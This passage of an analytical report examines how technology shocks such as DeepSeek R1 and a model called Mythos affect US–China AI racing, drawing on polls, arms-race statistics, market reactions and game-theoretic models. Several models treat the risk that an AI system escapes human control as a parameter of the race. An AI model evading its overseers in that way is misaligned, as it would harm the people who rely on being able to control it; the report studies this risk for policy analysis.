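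| Choice offered | January 2025 (1,228 people) | June 2026 (1,007 likely voters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 48 to 18, 34 unsure | 63 to 17, 20 unsure |
| Safety standards, or no regulation | 73 to 7, 20 unsure | 78 to 8, 14 unsure |
| Safety standards, or a ban | 58 to 20, 22 unsure | 66 to 21, 13 unsure |
| More concerned about AI, or more excited | 50 to 25 | 56 to 18 |

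Support for a ban over no regulation rose by 15 points, which is too much for sampling error to explain. But the share of unsure people fell by 14 points, and it also fell in the other two policy rows. Likely voters tend to have firmer opinions than a general sample, so the change of sample may explain part of the rise.

Mythos does not seem to have caused the rise in concern. In January, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) had already found that 55 percent of respondents in states with close Senate races were concerned about AI and 19 percent were excited. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In March, 55 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, up 11 points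 in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). People worried most about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73 percent in 2025.

The release of ChatGPT had a clearer effect on opinion. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a Swiss survey, from before and after the release, on whether AI should help with decisions such as hiring or releasing prisoners. The share of answers calling the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 percent. One possible reason for the clearer effect is that hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT, while few ever used Mythos.

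*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more willing to support its military use, a result the researchers had not expected. People may want their own army to have a technology they fear, but the correlation can't prove that this is the reason.

### What Chinese respondents say

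In July and September 2025, Tsinghua University's CISS asked 2,000 people in mainland China to rate threats to the country from 1 to 5 (*Chinese Outlook on International Security*, 2025). Competition with the United States scored highest, at 3.60, and a technological blockade scored 3.28. Advanced AI escaping control scored 2.86, below most of the other threats. About 60 percent of respondents rated competition with the United States a high or fairly high threat, twice the share that rated uncontrolled AI that way.

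About 61 percent of elite Chinese students surveyed in 2024 thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States worked together, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. A version of the *Survey* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, compares polls on pausing AI. Support was 27 percent in a Chinese poll and between 51 and 61 percent in two American ones. So Chinese respondents may support talks without sharing the American fear of the technology.

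Chinese public opinion also responds to events. Pollsters were still interviewing for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* when China and the United States announced a trade truce on 12 May 2025. The share of respondents who thought trade with America strengthened China's security was 68 percent before the announcement and 74 percent after it. No comparable survey seems to have been under way when DeepSeek released R1.

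All these answers should be read with some caution. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that the researchers behind one such survey suspected self-censorship. Respondents had named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends, which one of the researchers thought went against common sense in China.

### Experiments with the message

Researchers do not seem to have tested a "Sputnik moment" message on a large sample. The closest study is *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which 42 members of an online group judged how likely four kinds of US–China cooperation were. About half first imagined themselves as a president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, which may have raised their estimates. The estimates don't show whether people wanted cooperation.

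*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the most relevant large experiment. One group read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people, and a control group read no article. All four groups then rated their agreement with two statements, one supporting more military AI even if it risked a worse arms race, and one supporting cooperation with China even if America lost some advantages.

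Only the Musk version had a clear effect, cutting agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Average agreement was already weak, so the shift was small if the 27 percent is a share of the average score. The message about staying ahead changed nothing, perhaps because everyone, including the control group, had first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" and so already had a race in mind. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the men quoted.

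Respondents' support for more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China, with a correlation of -0.05. Many voters evidently see no conflict between the two, which leaves a government free to pursue either or both.

Other experiments have covered related subjects. In *Space Funding and Geopolitical Competition*, Fehrler, Hornuf and Vrankar (2025) warn that comparing countries can reduce support for space funding, whereas people who talk of Sputnik moments hope to increase it. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China and found that citizens of the declining power were more critical of economic cooperation. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, messages about a threat from China shifted the foreign-policy views of Democrats and Republicans in parallel, whoever the speaker was, but did not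 make either party like the other more.

The Chinese evidence is about trade. CISS had some respondents read news reports before rating the United States out of 100. Those who read nothing gave it 40.7 on average. The average was 35.3 after negative reports, 48.1 after positive ones and 49.8 after neutral ones. Neutral reports raised the score as much as positive ones did, which suggests that people start with a worse image of America than ordinary news would support.

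The evidence on rules is more consistent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China and the United States, to choose between hypothetical policies with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 Americans, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that majorities in both parties supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Pollsters have asked much less often about agreements that name China, which are a harder test of support.

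### Why polls are a weak guide to policy

Opinions on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026, 57 percent wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the alternative included safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. At the 1958 seminar Raymond Bauer, another social psychologist, recalled a similar case from 1945, when a majority of Americans wanted to keep tariffs where they were while 75 percent wanted to extend the law that allowed cuts. Majorities for "regulation" in AI polls are large enough to persist when the wording changes, but majorities for spending more to compete with China have been tested much less.

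The experiments measure what people think minutes after reading a paragraph. Such effects often shrink within weeks, and in real life people also hear opposing messages.

Officials may ignore public opinion. Bauer described members of Congress during the tariff debates of 1953–55 who paid little attention to polls, sent out slanted questionnaires, and received mail that was 90 percent in favour of protection. One member found support for his position at a meeting held on a weekday morning, when mainly business people could attend.

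Polls have shown that most Americans favour caution on AI since at least June 2024. In that time Washington cancelled its safety rules and then, after Mythos, began checking models before release, so here too a change in public opinion can't explain the turn. That support for caution may explain why voters resisted it so little.

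## Statistics: spending, markets and arms-race data

Most Americans told pollsters in 2025 that they wanted more government investment in AI, but budgets and share prices show what governments and investors did. Political scientists have compiled two centuries of data on rival countries' military spending, mainly to find out whether arms races lead to war. Economists have recently measured what investors and programmers did in the weeks around AI shocks.

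### Richardson's equations

The statistical study of arms races began with Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. The number k measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures "fatigue", the burden of the arms it already has. Richardson called g "grievance", meaning reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's current arms. The corresponding numbers for the second country are l, b and h. Britain's rule before 1914 of keeping a navy as large as the next two combined is an example of the reaction that k measures.

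Suppose two countries each spend 50 a year, with k and l at 0.3, a and b at 0.5, and g and h at 10. Neither changes its spending, because 15 − 25 + 10 is zero. Then a technology shock frightens country A and raises its grievance from 10 to 14. If each country adjusts once a year, their spending changes like this:

| Country | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
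| A | 50 | 54 | 56 | 57.4 | 62.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 57.5 |

B experienced no shock but ends up spending 15 percent more. If B had not reacted, A would have stopped at 58, so more than a third of A's increase is a reaction to B's extra spending.

The increases die out because each country wants to spend only 60 cents more for every extra dollar its rival spends. If k and l were 0.6, each would want to spend $1.20 more, and spending would grow without limit. In general, spending settles down when ab is greater than kl. Robert Jervis's example of attack and defence follows the same logic. A shock that only raises g therefore lifts spending to a new level, but one that raises k, a country's sensitivity to its rival, could start a runaway race. A few years of budget figures would rarely be enough to distinguish the two kinds of shock.

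Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, show that spending can also swing up and down by growing amounts if countries react to old information, even when ab is greater than kl. By their formula, the longest delay that avoids this in the example is just under two years. They conclude that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, but their equations model levels of arms, not decisions to go to war.

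Richardson tested his model on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the unstable version predicts. Smith points out that the same growth could come from each country's own arms industry, or from two countries reacting to a third. He finds little evidence that such equations stay stable over time. The best example of a stable fit was India and Pakistan, whose spending fitted the model from 1962 to 1997, but the fit then broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out decisions like Eisenhower's refusal in October 1957 to match the Russians in every field.

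### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers who compile arms-race data usually look for two rivals whose military spending rises quickly at the same time. In 1979 Wallace smoothed each side's spending growth rate and multiplied the two together, so a high score was meant to show a mutual build-up. Of the 99 disputes between states he examined, 28 followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

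Wallace's method inflated those results. Multiplying two countries' growth rates can give a high score to a build-up by one side, since 30 percent and 5 percent score slightly higher than 12 percent on both sides. He also split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which supplied most of his cases of races that ended in war. When the political scientist Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with a different measure, 3 of 13 disputes that followed a race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 other disputes. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

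In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) tested competing measures of arms races on competing lists of disputes and found a positive link with war each time. With Diehl's measure and 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed a race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the 204 that did not follow one (8 percent). Disputes after a race were therefore about three times as likely to become wars, although nearly three-quarters of them did not, and more than half of the wars had no race before them. Excluding the pairs of disputing countries from the world wars changed the results little. Sample also found that many races earlier researchers had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

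All these studies started from disputes, so they miss any build-up that scared a rival into avoiding one. This biases them against the idea that arms keep the peace. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races among rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. They still found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. They also tried to allow for hostility that might cause both the arms and the war, and found no sign that races deterred anyone.

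That is the best answer so far to whether arms races are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that they cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had asked for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The data are also of little use for studying technology shocks, because they begin after a race has started and don't record what started it.

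### What spending data miss

Technology shocks mostly start races to build better weapons, not just more of them, and these races barely show up in spending figures. American defence spending grew by about 2 percent a year in the three years after Sputnik, which was not unusual by Wallace's standard. Launcher counts can also mislead. They would have suggested that the race stopped with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, when both sides were still adding warheads.

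Smith notes that military spending measures inputs, and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. He reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that with some new military technologies, the leader gains more from each extra dollar. A country that is behind then does better to choose a different weapon, such as terrorism, so the two sides' budgets need not rise together. Defence budgets are an even worse measure for AI because they leave out spending by private companies, which pay for most of its development.

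Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races in quantity, especially long ones, were more likely to end in war than races in quality. If he was right, the finding that races precede wars may not apply to the competition in quality that follows a shock like Sputnik or R1. Crescenzi and Diehl also wanted researchers to rely less on spending figures, but measuring improvements in weapons requires judging how much better the new ones are.

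### Two Chinese models and two market falls

Share prices respond within hours, so they are better than annual budgets for studying sudden events. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares share prices around the releases of R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table gives percentage changes over each period.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
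| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| American semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| MiniMax (China) | not listed | −17.1 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (China) | not listed | −35.1 |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens (the word fragments a model produces), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and sold Nvidia shares. K3 cost $15, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less to run. K3 therefore added another model at roughly the going rate, which was worst for other Chinese laboratories that sold similar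 models and had no other large business.

These are raw price changes, and both periods fell during earnings season. The July 2026 period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. A full event study would estimate how each share normally moves with the market and subtract that. Subtracting only the S&P 500's fall still leaves Nvidia down 15.5 percentage points in January 2025 and 3.1 in July 2026. The January drop is hard to explain without DeepSeek, but the July drop could easily have other causes.

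A study that dated the DeepSeek shock to the release of R1 on 20 January would have missed most of the reaction, because share prices fell a week later. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about DeepSeek in seventeen communities on the social network Bluesky. Computer scientists and AI researchers posted a little more after the release, but most other groups hardly noticed until 27 January. That day DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value. Posts about DeepSeek soon fell back to a low level and stayed there. The company's technical paper had been public for a week before prices fell, so the fall shows when investors began to pay attention, not when the information became available.

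### Did cheap models end the build-out?

Investors feared that companies would cancel data centres if good models were cheap to train. On 24 January 2025, the last trading day before the fall, Meta had announced that it would spend $60–65 billion on capital projects that year, up from about $39 billion in 2024. It kept the plan when it reported its results five days later. In early February Alphabet told investors to expect about $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. By October all three had raised their plans, to $70–72 billion at Meta, $91–93 billion at Alphabet and about $125 billion at Amazon. Their combined plans were about two-thirds more than they had spent in 2024.

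Nvidia's sales show that the money reached chipmakers. Taboga reports that they rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. He also estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to the closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 percent, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. He describes this as the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use.

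OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, so the fall in the American share probably overstates the change elsewhere. Spending rose after R1's release, contrary to the fear that it would drop. It is much harder to say whether R1 made the build-out larger, because companies were already increasing their spending before the release, and there is no similar group that hadn't heard of R1 to compare them with.

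### Chinese developers and American controls

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) had a comparison group for studying whether American restrictions pushed Chinese programmers towards open AI software. They counted "forks", copies of a project that developers make on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on themselves. They studied four events, the 2022 law funding the American chip industry and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

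The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among developers counted as Chinese and by 0.012 among those counted as American. The difference of 0.131, about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, is the estimated effect. The effect was largest around the export controls.

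Subtracting the American change removes anything that excited programmers in both countries equally, such as a popular new model, but not events that affected only China. The October 2022 controls came out at the end of a Chinese national holiday week, so activity would have recovered anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared language-model projects with other software, which a holiday would affect too, but the figures above cover language models only. DeepSeek released V3 in the five weeks after the December 2024 controls, and Chinese developers may have been reacting to that release.

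The weakest part of the study is its method for identifying Chinese users, which assigns forks made up to a certain hour of the day to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the hours assigned to China include the European working day and the morning in New York. That would mix the two groups and make it hard to tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the estimate.

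Other measures in the study support a narrower conclusion. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote relatively more papers than Americans on running AI with less computing power, as a chip shortage would encourage. But Chinese policy had favoured open and collaborative software since the Internet Plus plan of 2015, so the controls probably strengthened an existing preference. The results also depend heavily on the choice of data. Chinese models appear in papers by researchers at American companies but hardly at all in American patents, perhaps because lawyers prefer to leave them out.

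### Governments as a harder case

Researchers have far less data on government budgets, which each country sets once a year, than on programmers, who are numerous and leave daily records. Comparing the United States after Sputnik with its allies would not help much, because the allies were exposed to the same shock. Researchers could instead compare programmes within one country, expecting a shock to raise spending more in the field it concerns than in others.

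A difference-in-differences estimate based on the White House's spring 2025 budget proposal could overstate DeepSeek's effect on AI funding. The proposal spared AI research from most of its science cuts, and the estimate would count that relative gain as an effect of DeepSeek. But the administration had made AI a priority before the market fell on 27 January and might have protected AI research in any case. To use the comparison, a researcher would need a draft of the budget from before that date.

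## Formal models: when news of a rival's advance makes racing rational

Budgets and share prices record what people did after a shock, but not whether it made sense. Formal models specify each side's choices and what each outcome is worth to it, which makes it possible to work out what a rational government would do. In these models each state chooses while expecting its rival to choose too, whereas Richardson's equations leave out decisions. A model cannot prove that a government reasoned this way, but it can identify which beliefs a shock would have to change to make racing rational.

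### Two simple games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other, whether the other races or holds back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, where a hunter who doubts the others will wait for the stag goes after the hare.

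Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace towards human-level AI or a faster and less careful one. The first to arrive receives A and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of arriving first, but one that holds back while its rival races has a smaller chance, w. If either country races, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system. Before subtracting c, racing alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − w) × (A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

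Suppose second place is worth 2, the shared cost is 3, and w is one in four. The table shows one country's payoff under their formula with these invented numbers.

| Value of first place | Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | Race | 5 | 3 |
| 18 | Hold back | 10 | 3 |
| 18 | Race | 11 | 7 |

When first place is worth 10, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because restraint yields 6 and racing yields 5. When first place is worth 18, the country should race whatever it expects its rival to do, even though both would prefer the 10 from mutual restraint to the 7 from a race. A shock that persuades both governments that coming first matters more can therefore destabilize a previously stable arrangement. A shock that increases a shared danger has the opposite effect. If the harm rises from 3 to 5, the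 game becomes a stag hunt again, even with the larger prize.

A shock can also start a race by reducing trust, even if the payoffs stay the same. In this model's stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from racing alone divided by the shared cost. This threshold is two-thirds in the upper half of the table, so racing becomes rational if news of a secret programme cuts a government's trust from 80 to 50 percent. A larger prize raises the threshold, which reaches 92 percent when first place is worth 13. Once the gain exceeds the cost, racing is rational however much a government trusts its rival.

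In a longer version of the game, countries choose again each round until somebody builds human-level AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when human-level AI seems far off, provided that developing carefully earns more in the meantime. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table and suppose that holding back earns 0.25 more per round than racing alone. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of human-level AI arriving in any round is below 20 percent. A rival's breakthrough that makes human-level AI look imminent could start a race even if nobody thinks the prize has grown. The condition that careful development earns more is doubtful, though, because a faster developer would normally expect to earn more along the way.

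In the model, racing is the best response to a rival's racing partly because of the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do. A country that joins a race therefore adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those worth changing. If a second racer made disaster more likely, a government that feared disaster might hold back even while its rival raced.

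*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in a single round each country's best policy is to sabotage the other.

### Choosing how much safety to give up

A government in these games either races or holds back, whereas real ones decide how many precautions to skip. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model that decision. Each of two states has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so every bit of safety costs an equal amount of performance. The chance that the first state wins is

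e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) / (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂)))

where m is decisiveness, or how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance when m is 4 and a 73 percent chance when m is 10. The winner then puts the technology to use and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, using its own s. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. Losing to a rival that deploys the technology safely is worth 1 minus "enmity", the cost of seeing that rival win.

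The following example is worked out here from the paper's set-up. Suppose that each state knows the other's capability and that enmity is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. Each state then wants to maximise its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. More safety raises the first number and lowers the second, and the best balance is

s = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning)

Two equal states each win half the time, so both choose a safety level of s = 2/m. When m is 4, they choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one state is ahead by 0.5, the leader raises its safety to about 0.72, while the laggard cuts its safety to 0.38. The leader wins about 65 percent of the time, and the overall risk falls to about 40 percent.

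The same method gives the risk when one state is mistaken about the gap. In the last two rows of the table, the other state knows both the true gap and that the first state is mistaken.

| Situation | Risk when m = 4 | Risk when m = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state is ahead by 0.5 and both know it | 40% | 58% |
| The states are equal and both know it | 50% | 80% |
| The states are equal but one thinks it is ahead by 0.5 | 34% | 59% |
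| One state is ahead by 0.5 but thinks it is behind by 0.5 | 63% | 87% |

The danger rises on news that a laggard has caught up and falls on news of a wide gap. The third row resembles a country before a shock like Sputnik. The complacent state takes care because it expects to win, which lets its rival take some care too. When the truth comes out, the risk rises from 34 to 50 percent, although neither side's technology has changed. The worst case is the last row, in which a leader mistakenly thinks it is behind, as the United States did when the Soviet Union hid its missile numbers.

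Washington may have learned from R1 both that the gap with China was small and that a lead was easy to lose. If the gap fell from 0.5 to zero and decisiveness fell from 10 to 4, the risk would drop from 58 to 50 percent. A government that learned only that the gap had closed would face a more dangerous race.

Enmity matters as much as decisiveness. Equal states choose a safety level of s = 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With m at 4, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 cuts the risk from 50 to 33 percent, and reducing it to 0.5 cuts the risk to zero. Risk rises if the loser can also cause a disaster. If both states' safety counted equally, the risk for equal rivals with m at 4 and enmity at 1 would be 75 percent, because each would get only half the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI better than the basic one, since companies that are behind still release their models.

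Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask whether secrecy is safer than openness. In their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. Openness stops weak states from taking risks in a race they can't win, but it also lets well-matched states see that cutting corners might decide the outcome. This second effect matters more as the race becomes more decisive.

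They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British knew roughly what they had to build, and the race intensified. The Manhattan Project's spending reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The United States went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and others had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example is suggestive, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the urgency, and scientists had calculated before the test that ignition was very unlikely.

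Their reading of Sputnik has a similar weakness. They class the space race as high-risk because the launch publicly revealed a close rival. Sputnik did make Washington hurry, but the failed Vanguard launch harmed nobody in the Soviet Union. They concede in a note that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races. Eisenhower's haste therefore supports their account of effort better than their account of shared disaster.

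### Hostile laggards

A laggard that catches up does not always make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result by letting states wait. In its model, two rivals gradually learn more about a risky technology, and at any time each can deploy it or wait to understand the dangers better.

If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so its progress adds to the danger, as in the worked example. But a laggard that is very hostile and fairly capable will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because that is its only chance. Catching up lets it match its rival without gambling, which lowers the shared risk.

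In both models, the lagging state is more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a wide gap safer because the careful leader usually wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a laggard that can act before the leader has finished, and that gains the knowledge to be careful by catching up. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing tends to relax its AI rules when it feels behind, which fits the second model. But many of those rules concerned political content and the power of technology companies, so they are an imperfect measure of safety.

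In the same model, if states are not using the most dangerous version of a technology, engineers who make it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it. This can cancel the safety benefit or even increase the risk.

Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, starts from the fact that a single innovation can upset the balance of power. Her example is the American missile shield planned in the 1980s, which could have made Soviet nuclear weapons much less valuable. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, models how hard rivals work at different points in such a race. In this model, countries spend most on research when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, but both increase their efforts when the laggard catches up.

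On this view, a shock like Sputnik or R1 should increase spending on both sides. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues about the intensity of close races, but more effort need not mean more danger. Two rivals could spend heavily and still take care, so Koubi's result is compatible with that of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The missile freeze of 1972 shows both caution and continued effort, since the two governments struck a bargain at rough parity while still adding warheads.

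*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side gains by keeping to the pact, so no outside body needs to enforce it. When being ahead is very valuable, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. News that a rival has caught up could therefore rule out a bargain that was possible before.

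### Why self-interest might favour restraint

Several recent models conclude that restraint can be in a state's own interest, even without any concern for the rest of humanity.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions usually used to justify a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. But if China knew it was about to lose its ability to deter an attack, it would have reason to bomb or sabotage American data centres first. A decisive advantage would also require a very sudden jump in ability, which would leave developers less time to learn to control the system. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans.

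Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore think inspection could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

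In their example, the decision to race depends heavily on the estimates. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If Washington thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it will race. If it put the Chinese figure at 5 percent, it would wait. A shock like R1 could easily raise an official's estimate from 5 to 20 percent.

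The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects the advantage from AI to build up slowly, through the economy, can favour competition without contradiction. Katzke and Futerman also assume that outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. That now looks harder, because Anthropic wrote that some of its Mythos model's hacking skills emerged from general improvements.

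Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a pause becomes rational. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Unlike some earlier modellers, they allow C to exceed 1, so the harm from a catastrophe can be greater than the value of a safe win.

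In the model, evenly matched rivals with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence both race if C is below about 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above about 2.2. In between, the game is a stag hunt. When states are more certain of what it takes, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, because a small burst of speed is then more likely to decide the race. A rival's breakthrough could therefore encourage racing just by showing that the goal is within reach.

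If the rivals are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. In the moderate case with C at 1.2, a capability gap of 0.2 is enough to cause this, and closing the gap turns the game back into a stag hunt. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a laggard's progress can help.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. But the government actions they cite, such as President Biden's order on AI safety, date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump reversed American policy. The US government's checks on new models after Mythos are better evidence for their claim. The 15 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from surveys of researchers' expectations.

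In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the better of the firms' two AI models is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

If the risk of disaster from racing is low, the firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, moving only as fast as safety research. At intermediate levels either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced and 5 percent if both paced themselves. If the yearly chance of disaster from racing is constant, pacing is better for both once that chance exceeds 5 percent. Faster safety research and greater patience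 also favour pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that keeps new AI models to itself can build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer the delay, the greater the temptation. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness could be dangerous in a very decisive race, but in their analysis states choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms can respond to a breach later, so they benefit from discovering it quickly. An announcement like Anthropic's, which disclosed a model that the public couldn't use, might therefore support restraint between companies that expect to keep competing, but alarm a government that thinks the contest is nearly over.

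Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own profits, so their result does not depend on good intentions. They think the result might extend to the United States and China, but a government that fears conquest is unlikely to measure the harm of a disaster in lost future profits.

### Where beliefs come from

All these models show what follows from a given set of beliefs, but a shock matters mainly because it may change those beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one view of the prize and the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both know how decisive the race is. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact and suggest beliefs as a subject for later work.

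In practice, people learn different things from the same event, as Trump and Schumer did from R1. The belief in a prize for coming first seems especially important. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about human-level AI, participants who believed in such a prize wanted a more aggressive American response.

Rivals may also disagree about the value of the prize, and in the simple game one government's belief that it is large can be enough to make both countries race. Suppose one country thinks first place is worth 18 and the other thinks it is worth 10. The first races whatever the other does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but because the first is racing, it gets 3 from racing and 1 from holding back, so it races too.

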